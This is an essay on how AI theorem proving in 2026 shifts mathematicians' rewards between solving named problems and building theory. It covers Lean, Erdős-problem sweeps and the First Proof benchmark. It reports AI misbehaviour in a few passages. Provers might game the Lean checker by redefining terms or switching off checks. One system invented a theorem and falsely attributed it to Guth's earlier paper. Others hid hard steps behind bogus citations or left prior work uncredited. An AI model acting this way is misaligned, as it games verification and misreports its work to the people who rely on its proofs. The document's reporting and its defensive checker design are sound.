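# How AI theorem proving changes the rewards for solving famous problems and for building theory in mathematics

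## Problems, theories and machine-checked proofs

AI theorem proving is the use of artificial intelligence to find proofs of mathematical statements. The idea dates from 1956, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved some early theorems of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For decades most working mathematicians took little interest in such programs, as Yang-Hui He recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). That changed in 2026, when AI systems settled several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

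These results matter to mathematicians' livelihoods. Mathematicians work for credit, meaning the reputation, jobs, prizes and funding that a piece of work brings. Under the convention of priority, credit for a result goes to whoever establishes it first. A machine that establishes a result first upsets this arrangement, and how badly depends on the kind of work a mathematician does.

### The basic terms

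A proof derives a statement step by step from things already known, and ultimately from axioms, a short list of assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe or suspect is true but have neither proved nor disproved. A single exception, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove a claim about every object of some kind. For example, 2 is a counterexample to the claim that all prime numbers are odd.

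Some open questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are well known enough to have a name. Solving one brings immediate credit because people far outside the specialty already know that it matters and that others have failed to solve it.

Theory building means creating definitions, frameworks and general methods that organise an area and make later results easier to state and prove. A familiar example from school is coordinate geometry, which represents curves as equations in x and y. Anyone who knows algebra can then attack questions in geometry, including many that the inventors of coordinates never thought of.

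### Gowers's two cultures

The best-known account of this division is *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), an essay by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medallist. Gowers says that theory-builders see solving problems as a way to understand mathematics better, while problem-solvers want to understand mathematics so that they can solve problems. Most mathematicians would see some truth in both attitudes but agree more strongly with one.

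Gowers's example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer in 1984 that he had practically never started with a particular goal. Atiyah talked to people, followed up connections and let questions emerge. Paul Erdős, at the other end, left an enormous stock of problems and solutions and rather less theory. The labels describe only priorities, and Gowers thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone does one sort of work exclusively.

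When Gowers wrote his essay, theory-building subjects were fashionable. He defended the others, above all combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks of points and links. He traced its low standing to the reasonable argument that mathematicians produce far too much for anyone to remember, so the results that last are those a later generation can organise and explain concisely. Subjects with grand general theorems visibly meet this standard, but combinatorics looks from outside like a collection of clever, unconnected puzzles.

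Gowers replied that combinatorics does have organising principles, but that they are found within proofs and rarely appear as theorems. Erdős's lower bound for the Ramsey number R(k) is an example. Suppose every pair in a set of N points is joined by a red or blue link. R(k) is the smallest N for which every such colouring contains k points whose mutual links all have the same colour. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) with a short argument in which a coin toss decides the colour of each link. A given group of k points has k(k−1)/2 links, so the chance that they all match is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of possible groups gives the average number of single-colour groups, which is below one when N = 2^(k/2). Some colouring must therefore have none, although the argument does not show how to find it.

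The bound has few uses. The proof became famous because it taught people to try a random example when a problem's constraints seem to push the best example toward an even spread. Gowers also explained why it was worth spending months trying to improve the upper bound of 4^k on the same number, a problem others saw as a mere puzzle. No trick specific to that problem seemed likely to work, so a solution would almost certainly introduce a new technique.

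In the essay, Gowers noted that some results survive simply because they solve very famous problems, but that few people will read even these closely if they don't fit into a larger framework. He also worried that mathematicians from one culture decide the careers of people in the other, often without understanding much of what those people do.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When n is 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². He added that he had a marvellous proof but the margin was too narrow for it. Nobody found a proof for over 350 years, and mathematicians now think Fermat was mistaken in believing he had one. The problem still attracted great public interest. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), an article by Anthropic,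 the AI company that makes the model Claude, a prize of 100,000 marks in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year.

The solution came from a theory that seems at first to have nothing to do with Fermat. Half of it concerns elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² + y = x³ − x². For a prime p, mathematicians count the solutions when only remainders after division by p matter, add one for a point at infinity, and subtract the total from p + 1. For this curve the total is 5 at each of the primes 2, 3 and 5, so the results are −2, −1 and 1.

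The other half concerns modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that can be written as infinite series. One of these series begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵. The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are −2, −1 and 1, the same numbers that the curve gives for the primes 2, 3 and 5. The agreement holds at every prime except 11, where the procedure for the curve does not apply. Kenneth Ribet used this pair as an example in *Galois representations and modular forms* (1995) and called the identity astounding. A curve is called modular if a modular form matches it in this way. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular.

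In the 1980s Gerhard Frey connected the modularity conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p of at least 5 (mathematicians had already dealt with the smaller exponents). Then the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would be so peculiar that it ought not to be modular. Ribet proved in 1986 that it could not be. From then on, anyone who proved the modularity conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This encouraged few people, and according to lecture notes from MIT, mathematicians took it as a sign of how hard the conjecture must be.

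Andrew Wiles announced in June 1993 that he could prove modularity for semistable curves, a large class that includes Frey's. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and the 129-page proof appeared in May 1995. This proved Fermat's Last Theorem, because a solution to Fermat's equation would produce a curve that must be modular by Wiles's theorem but cannot be modular by Ribet's.

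Wiles's work was both problem solving and theory building. Neither Fermat's equation nor Frey's curve appears in his theorem. In August 1994, while the gap in the proof of Fermat's theorem was still open, Ribet lectured on the new methods and judged them significant. They had already produced the first infinite family of modular elliptic curves that are all essentially different from one another. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor later used Wiles's ideas to prove the conjecture for all elliptic curves over the rationals. The theory went beyond the problem, but the problem gave it a target and an audience, and most people who have heard of modular forms have heard of them because of Fermat.

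### How a language model writes a proof, and how Lean checks one

An AI prover is a system that searches for proofs or counterexamples. Today it is usually a large language model running as one agent or many. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of a text from the text before it, then train it further by rewarding correct answers to problems. Given a statement to prove, the model generates a long stretch of working in which it tries an approach, tests a claim on small cases, drops that approach for another, and finally writes up the argument it has settled on. This process doesn't guarantee that each step follows from the last, so a fluent proof can be wrong.

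Work on a machine-checked proof can be quite messy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) prints extracts from a long run by a team of Claude agents. In one case, an agent had relied on the claim that certain coefficients have bounded denominators, and another agent objected. After a recalculation showed that the denominators grow without limit, the first agent gave up that approach but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true for some other reason. The agents also vetted most statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones that way.

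Human authors make mistakes too, and journals usually rely on referees to catch them, which is slow and does not always work. Yang-Hui He calls it an uncomfortable fact that some papers in the very best journals are wrong. Part of the trouble is that mathematicians leave out steps. About a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which every entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Stepan Nesterov writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that he knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in that form, which would be unbearably long.

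A proof assistant makes that standard practicable. Floris van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, separates it from the older automated theorem prover by what the user supplies. With an automated prover the user writes a statement, and the program finds a proof or fails. With a proof assistant the user writes both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is the proof assistant that most mathematicians now use. Rewriting a statement or proof in its language is called formalization. Here are three short statements in Lean:

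```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl

theorem two_minus_three : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl

theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

In each case a name follows the word `theorem`, the statement follows the last colon before `:=`, and the proof follows `:=`. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* presents the first line as the simplest theorem one can write. The proof in that line is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean to compute both sides and check that they agree.

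Lean accepts the second line, although it looks like a mistake. By default, Lean reads these numerals as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), where subtraction stops at zero. The proof is valid, but a reader who expects −1 has misread the statement. According to its official manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended.

The third item is Fermat's Last Theorem. The brackets introduce four natural numbers and the conditions on them, and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean lets the user carry on after a `sorry`, but a command that lists a theorem's axioms will show that it was used. A statement can therefore be written in Lean long before it is proved. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, without a proof, to Mathlib, the Lean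 community's shared library of mathematics.

A small program called the kernel verifies that every step of the finished proof obeys the rules, whether a person, a language model or a random generator wrote it. A contributor to Lean Zulip (2024), the community's chat forum, put the kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a cautious user can run several and compare the results. The user still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the checkers do not all share a bug, and that people have read the formal statement correctly, but this is much less than a referee has to take on trust.

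Proof assistants are useful for theory as well as for problems. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized perfectoid spaces, which were central to the work that won Peter Scholze a Fields Medal. According to He, mainstream mathematicians began using Lean after that project. Its code was still written by hand. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code any more because AI will generate it.

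In August 2026 Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, following a published exposition of Wiles's argument. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, had said beforehand that he was 99.9 per cent confident in Wiles's proof. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said the new version follows the early literature "and adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was far more impressed by what it showed about formalization.

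A checked proof can be this certain and this uninformative because the kernel checks each step against the rules and accepts the proof if every step passes. It does not identify Frey's curve as the central idea or distinguish it from thousands of routine lemmas. Gowers, by contrast, remembers that the proof of Erdős's bound is to colour at random and do the obvious calculations. Someone who remembers that can rebuild the proof and try the same method elsewhere. A patient author can organise Lean code so that the main idea stands out, but the kernel also accepts disorganised code. Anthropic itself does not want formal proofs to replace explanations for human readers. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that such readers want to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem is true.

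### Two opposite claims

AI may supply correct proofs whether or not anyone understands them, and one claim is that this pulls mathematics toward named problems. A named problem has a precise statement, Lean can certify the result, and the public may already have heard of it. Theory building has none of these advantages, and Rado, in *Three Cultures of Math*, a hobbyist's essay on the effects of AI, observes that it is hard even to explain to outsiders. On this view, money, computing power and attention will go where success is easiest to show.

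The opposite claim is that AI pushes human mathematicians toward theory. If machines settle conjectures faster and more cheaply than people can, few people will risk a career on settling one, and human work will shift to choosing definitions, building frameworks and deciding which questions deserve an answer. Rado makes half of this argument. He compares AI to doping that no one can ban and sees no future for mathematics as a contest. But he expects those who continue to do mathematics for its beauty, which is not quite the same as doing it to build theory.

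Both claims could be true at once, with companies moving toward named problems and mathematicians toward theory. But named problems may attract less interest once solving one no longer shows anything exceptional about the solver. And moving to theory protects mathematicians only if AI systems turn out to be worse at building theories than at proving theorems.

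## How AI systems attack a named problem

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Most AI provers now follow a similar routine. People supply a precise statement, and the system tries many times to settle it, mostly by combining known techniques. Other models, human experts or Lean then reject the wrong proofs, and somebody publishes the rest.

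### A statement that a machine can mark

The first step is to state the problem in a sentence or two of mathematics, which takes more work to get right than it seems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs erdosproblems.com, which collects the questions Paul Erdős posed or popularised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures there into a test. A system passes on a conjecture only by proving or disproving it in Lean. Contributors to an open-source library had already written 50 of the statements in Lean. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one matched the original problem.

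Some problems are not a single statement that can be proved or disproved. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, so the test contains three separate conjectures, one for each number. In an earlier sweep by another team, part of Erdős problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density". The AI disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

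Once people have fixed the statement of a problem, a program can search for a proof, recognise success and stop without supervision. Someone who wants a better definition, or a framework that would organise a whole area, can't automate the search in the same way, because no program can tell a good definition from a useless one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, hold that finding the right conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, but their test covers only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring the other work.

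### Long lists and low yields

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes between working horizontally and working vertically. Someone who works horizontally gives a system a list of problems and keeps the few it solves. Someone who works vertically stays with one problem and uses the model along the way. In *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, Litt describes a vast increase in available "semi-expert attention", with the Erdős problems as the example. Many of those problems had gone decades without a competent person spending a few days on them.

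The yields are low. Google DeepMind ran its system Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on turning such proofs into Lean, notes that only 13 of 200 graded candidate solutions (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Some of the 13 were old solutions that the system had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

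The other sweep that included problem 741 covered all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean library. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it and settled nine, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. In Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, each of five AI systems had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures (3 per cent), and the others settled none. The format may understate the systems' abilities, because a correct argument counts only if the system writes all of it in Lean, including any standard results that Mathlib lacks.

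| Sweep | Posed | Settled | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 13, some already in the literature | AI screening, then experts |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 Erdős conjectures | 2, by the best of five systems | Lean |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 open problems | 372, about 234 of them in full | Lean for 42 per cent |

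OpenAI's October release came from a sweep of 4,000 problems. The company says that it completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems in the release and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per complete solution. Even the higher figure is a small part of a mathematician's annual salary. Companies can also spend far more on a single problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes work it announced in September.

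Such calculations are hard to make for most announcements because companies seldom publish their failures. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, spoke in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

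Part of the difficulty had been choosing the right question, and those ten successes also showed people where to look. One of them established that nonsofic groups exist, meaning groups that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a report that two models already on the market then proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows.

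### Known techniques in unexpected places

Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples are now the smaller group, at 78 of the 372 problems in the October release. Applying known techniques is often modest work. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to standard arguments. But a known technique can also come from an area where specialists hadn't thought to look.

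In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. The task is to show that if every member of such a set is larger than some number x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. According to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability theory. ChatGPT worked with whole numbers instead, but Tao observed that its solution contained a link between numbers and probability.

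One can picture that link as a random walk that starts at a large number and repeatedly divides by prime powers. At n, the walk divides by any given prime power p^k that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, it goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each (dividing by 2 or by 4) and to 4 with probability 0.44 (dividing by 3). With a suitable random starting point, the walk visits a large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), which is the term that n contributes to Erdős's sum. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk cannot visit two members of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting the members therefore add up to at most 1.

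Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, compared the solution to a chess opening that everyone had overlooked because of human taste and convention.

A more famous problem followed a month later. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more pairs if it is scaled so that a distance that occurs often becomes the unit. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65.

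Such coincidences come from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Here 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, depending on which factors are chosen, and both lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number of choices. But the primes get bigger and the grid has to grow with them, so the number of unit distances per point rises more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

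In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by replacing the Gaussian integers with algebraic number fields, which can have a much higher degree. In such a field a single small prime can split into many factors, so the number of choices grows without larger primes. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that some sequences of these fields, called infinite class field towers, go on forever while staying well-behaved enough for the count to work. PixelMind AI, in a summary of the result, puts the gain in the exponent at roughly 0.014, which gives about n^1.014 pairs for arbitrarily large n. The conjecture ruled out any fixed gain, so even one this small disproves it.

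This was a horizontal success, because OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not aimed it at this one. The model searched for the proof autonomously, but people had compiled the collection, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Litt, who had been unimpressed by most earlier AI results, called this the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

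### Separating the right proofs from the wrong ones

The easiest way to check a proof is to have a language model review it. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, routinely have ChatGPT look for errors in its own proofs and revise them until it finds none. Castelvecchi adds that language models still miss many errors and flag some correct steps as errors. Repeating this check improves the proofs on average but cannot guarantee that any particular one is correct.

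Lean can check whether a proof is correct, provided that the formal statement is right and the AI system has not found a way around the checker. A system that searches for anything Lean will accept might redefine a word in the conjecture so that it becomes trivially true, or switch off part of the checking. In the FrontierMath test, a separate program therefore compares the submission's statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch in Lean's kernel.

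Checking a proof in Lean helps most when the proof is very long. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that proofs of a hundred pages were still beyond his company's models. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line. The formal statement of OpenAI's result takes nine lines, so a sceptic can read those and rely on Lean to check the proof.

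But only some results are formalized in Lean. Barreto used a tool from the company Math, Inc. to formalize and certify the solution to problem 1196 automatically, which was unusual. The formal proof ran to about 4,000 lines. In OpenAI's release, 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and the rest had to wait for human readers to check them. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

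### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, was set up to test how well these systems do when experts read all their output. Its questions are lemmas and other modest results from working mathematicians' own research. The contributors have proved these results but have not published the proofs, so each question has an answer that no model can have read.

The First Proof organisers posted the first ten questions in February 2026 and gave anyone a week to answer. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the AI systems collectively solved at least six, but there was no formal grading, and some of the proofs were nearly impossible to vet. People also helped with some entries. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* explains that staff picked the best of a few attempts on some problems. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest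 post by First Proof team member Kolda, quotes a journalist who thought that several entries came from weeklong dialogues in which mathematicians checked the work.

In the next round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions as journal referees would, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to see the proof again.

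Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed five, at a total cost of $117, or about $12 a problem. A harness from UCLA also passed five and cost $4,799. ProofCouncil, a harness from a mainly Zürich-based team, cost $3,186 and passed six of the nine problems it answered, including two that no other system solved. Its argument for one of those two, about a randomly driven heat equation, differed from the human one and impressed the referees. With their extra computing, the two harnesses therefore solved only two problems that ChatGPT alone did not.

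The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked for four or five months, spread over several years, on the research behind their question about lattices. ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth estimated that his question in metric geometry had taken him two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system came close to solving it. One system invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer from it.

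Such inventions are an extreme case of a pattern that the referees saw repeatedly. The systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but covered the hard one with only a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. This makes their proofs harder to referee than a bad human paper, in which the weak spots are usually easy to see.

By October the results were much better. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, using newer models, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, and every problem was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. As in June, nobody intervened during the runs, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the prompts, logs and source code needed to check this.

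First Proof is a fair test of how well a mathematician could delegate a lemma, but it is less informative about named problems. Every October question had a known proof of at most 12 pages, and its author knew beforehand whether it was true. Someone who starts on a famous conjecture knows neither how long the proof will be nor whether one exists. The score of two out of 68 on the hard Erdős conjectures, with a budget of $300 each, is a better guide to that situation, although it predates the October releases.

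### Publishing the result

The systems are weakest at turning a correct proof into a paper that other people can use. Three of the October proofs were withdrawn within four days and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Errors can also spread, because some of the papers rely on others. For example, a 62-page proof about whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

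AI systems have also failed to credit earlier work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Wood, a mathematician who examined the unit distance proof, said that very similar ideas were in the literature and had gone uncredited. She said this would be professional malpractice in a person who knew those results. In the June round of First Proof, three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the question. Two of them did not cite the paper, though they reused even its labels. By October the citations had improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

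Readers also struggle to find the main idea. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI-written paper in his field covers routine set-up at length, then introduces the crux deep in its fourth section as if it were obvious. There was also a Lean proof, but it gave him no understanding.

OpenAI tried to deal with this when it released its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. A ring-shaped ripple travelling inward becomes very tall at the centre, so a wave can become far more concentrated than it was at the start, but only for a moment. The conjecture gives an essentially best possible limit on the concentration over a whole interval of time, which is much stricter than any limit that holds at every instant.

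Mathematicians already knew that a proof in every dimension would settle two other central conjectures, Elias Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The restriction conjecture limits how strongly waves of one wavelength can pile up when they cross from many directions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. In the plane such a set can have zero area, but according to the conjecture it must still have dimension two, and in space it must have dimension three, and so on. The three-dimensional case was proved only in 2025.

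Kakeya sets are connected to waves because a wave can travel as a narrow beam, which sweeps out a thin tube. If a Kakeya set of smaller dimension existed, one could aim beams along its segments so that they overlapped heavily for a long time, which local smoothing rules out.

OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October 2026 and formalised it in Lean the next day. The company published it on 26 October, after asking outside experts how to do so. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and the experts as shepherds who organise groups to work out what the proofs mean.

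### One person, one problem

In vertical work, by contrast, a person filters the AI's output at every turn. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, wanted to prove that Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges to the right answer. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained interesting steps. Ryu put the correct parts into the next prompt, and after about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days. Quanta Magazine describes a similar process for Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues. A Google system proved a simple case so clearly that they could see how the general argument should go. They sketched it, and the system filled in the details.

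In an example from Litt's own work, the humans had to turn a vague puzzle into a statement that could be proved or disproved. He and two co-authors could only narrow down a quantity in a geometry paper to 50 or 51. They worked out some examples by hand and by computer, noticed a pattern and formulated a conjecture that would explain why the answer was 50. From there the process was the same as for an Erdős problem, and Google's Gemini Deep Think proved the conjecture by combining several rather obscure facts. Litt thinks no model could have proved the original claim unaided, and the mathematicians had also failed after an hour or two. Most of their other attempts to improve the paper this way produced dozens of pages of wrong arguments, which were difficult and unpleasant to sort through.

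For a while, mixed work of this kind was the norm. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the community's register of AI activity on the Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026, contains more entries for formalization, literature search and human–AI collaboration than for AI working alone. The autumn's results have shifted the balance towards autonomous work. First Proof has shown that current systems can prove a research lemma from its statement without human help, and OpenAI's sweep suggests that they can do the same for a small fraction of open problems. The evidence from the sweep is less certain because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results.

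## Why solving a named problem paid better than building a theory

Before AI systems could settle open problems, settling one was among the surest ways to make a career in mathematics. The French mathematician David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, lists the profession's unwritten rules in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026): definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. For the second rule he cites the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

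These rules come partly from snobbery, but they also exist because the people who decide careers often cannot follow the work they are judging, a difficulty that worried Gowers.

### What a solution shows at a glance

Suppose a hiring committee is considering a mathematician whose specialty none of its members shares, and who has settled a conjecture that stood in the textbooks for thirty years. Without reading the proof, the committee knows that the result is new, because the question was open, and hard, because other people had tried. People evidently wanted the answer too, since the question was in the textbooks. An expert only has to confirm that the proof is right. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that work is both novel and interesting.

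The other candidate has introduced a definition. Nobody had asked for it, because people rarely notice the lack of a concept they have never met. It also doesn't look difficult, since a good definition makes the work that follows look easy. Bessis recalls Jean-Pierre Serre's remark that his hundred-page paper on coherent sheaves, which gave algebraic geometry a new language, required no thinking and that his typewriter produced it by itself. The committee has to decide this spring, but the evidence for a definition is what other people manage to do with it, and that can take ten years or more to appear.

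A solved problem therefore served as an easily observed proxy for what mathematicians actually wanted, which was new ideas. Bessis defends the old system on these grounds, saying it worked for millennia and comparing the solution of a big conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" of real conceptual innovation, meaning a token that is easy to check and very hard to fake. People are so bad at brute-force proof that they had to develop new concepts before they could prove a hard theorem, so rewarding theorems also rewarded new ideas.

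In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University judges the same arrangement more harshly. He says that funders treated theorems as the product long before language models existed, while nothing paid directly for understanding. He invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and notes that this had already happened to publication counts. His complaint and Bessis's defence are compatible. Theorems can be a tolerable proxy for understanding as long as the easiest way to prove them is to understand the mathematics, but that stops being true when machines can easily produce proofs.

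Mathematicians have not always ranked their work like this. Barak points out that Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous more for organising known results than for new discoveries. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs through equation-solving contests, so they kept their best formulas secret.

### Priority

The priority rule discourages secrecy because a discoverer earns credit only by making the discovery public. The sociologist Robert Merton described this arrangement in 1957. He argued that scientists keep no property in a discovery except recognition for having made it first, so they quarrel over that recognition. He did not attribute the quarrels to vanity, because modest people and bystanders with nothing to gain also took part.

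The priority rule suits theorems because a theorem has an exact statement, and a dated manuscript with a correct proof shows who had it first. A theory usually has no such date. The most famous priority dispute in mathematics was over a theory, the calculus. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the 1660s, and Leibniz published a different one, with better notation, in 1684. Their supporters argued for decades about who had invented what, and historians now credit both.

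It would be similarly hard to say who first had each of the ideas behind Bessis's own definitions, which concern Garside groupoids, a kind of algebraic structure. In *Garside categories, periodic loops and cyclic sets*, Bessis credits Daan Krammer with introducing these groupoids and mentions a related notion that François Digne and Jean Michel had studied independently.

Priority also discourages people from finishing other people's work. Bessis says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He saw how to prove it while preparing his last invited conference talk, added it as a remark at the bottom of the final slide, and hoped that some younger mathematician would write it up as part of a broader theory. He later realised that by claiming the result he had destroyed the incentive to do so. The credit for discovery was already taken, and a careful write-up would earn too little credit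 to attract anyone.

### Lists and medals

Problem lists strengthened the system by making clear in advance which solutions would earn recognition. David Hilbert presented ten open problems at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900, and the printed version of his lecture had 23. Hermann Weyl later said that solving one of them put a mathematician in an honours class.

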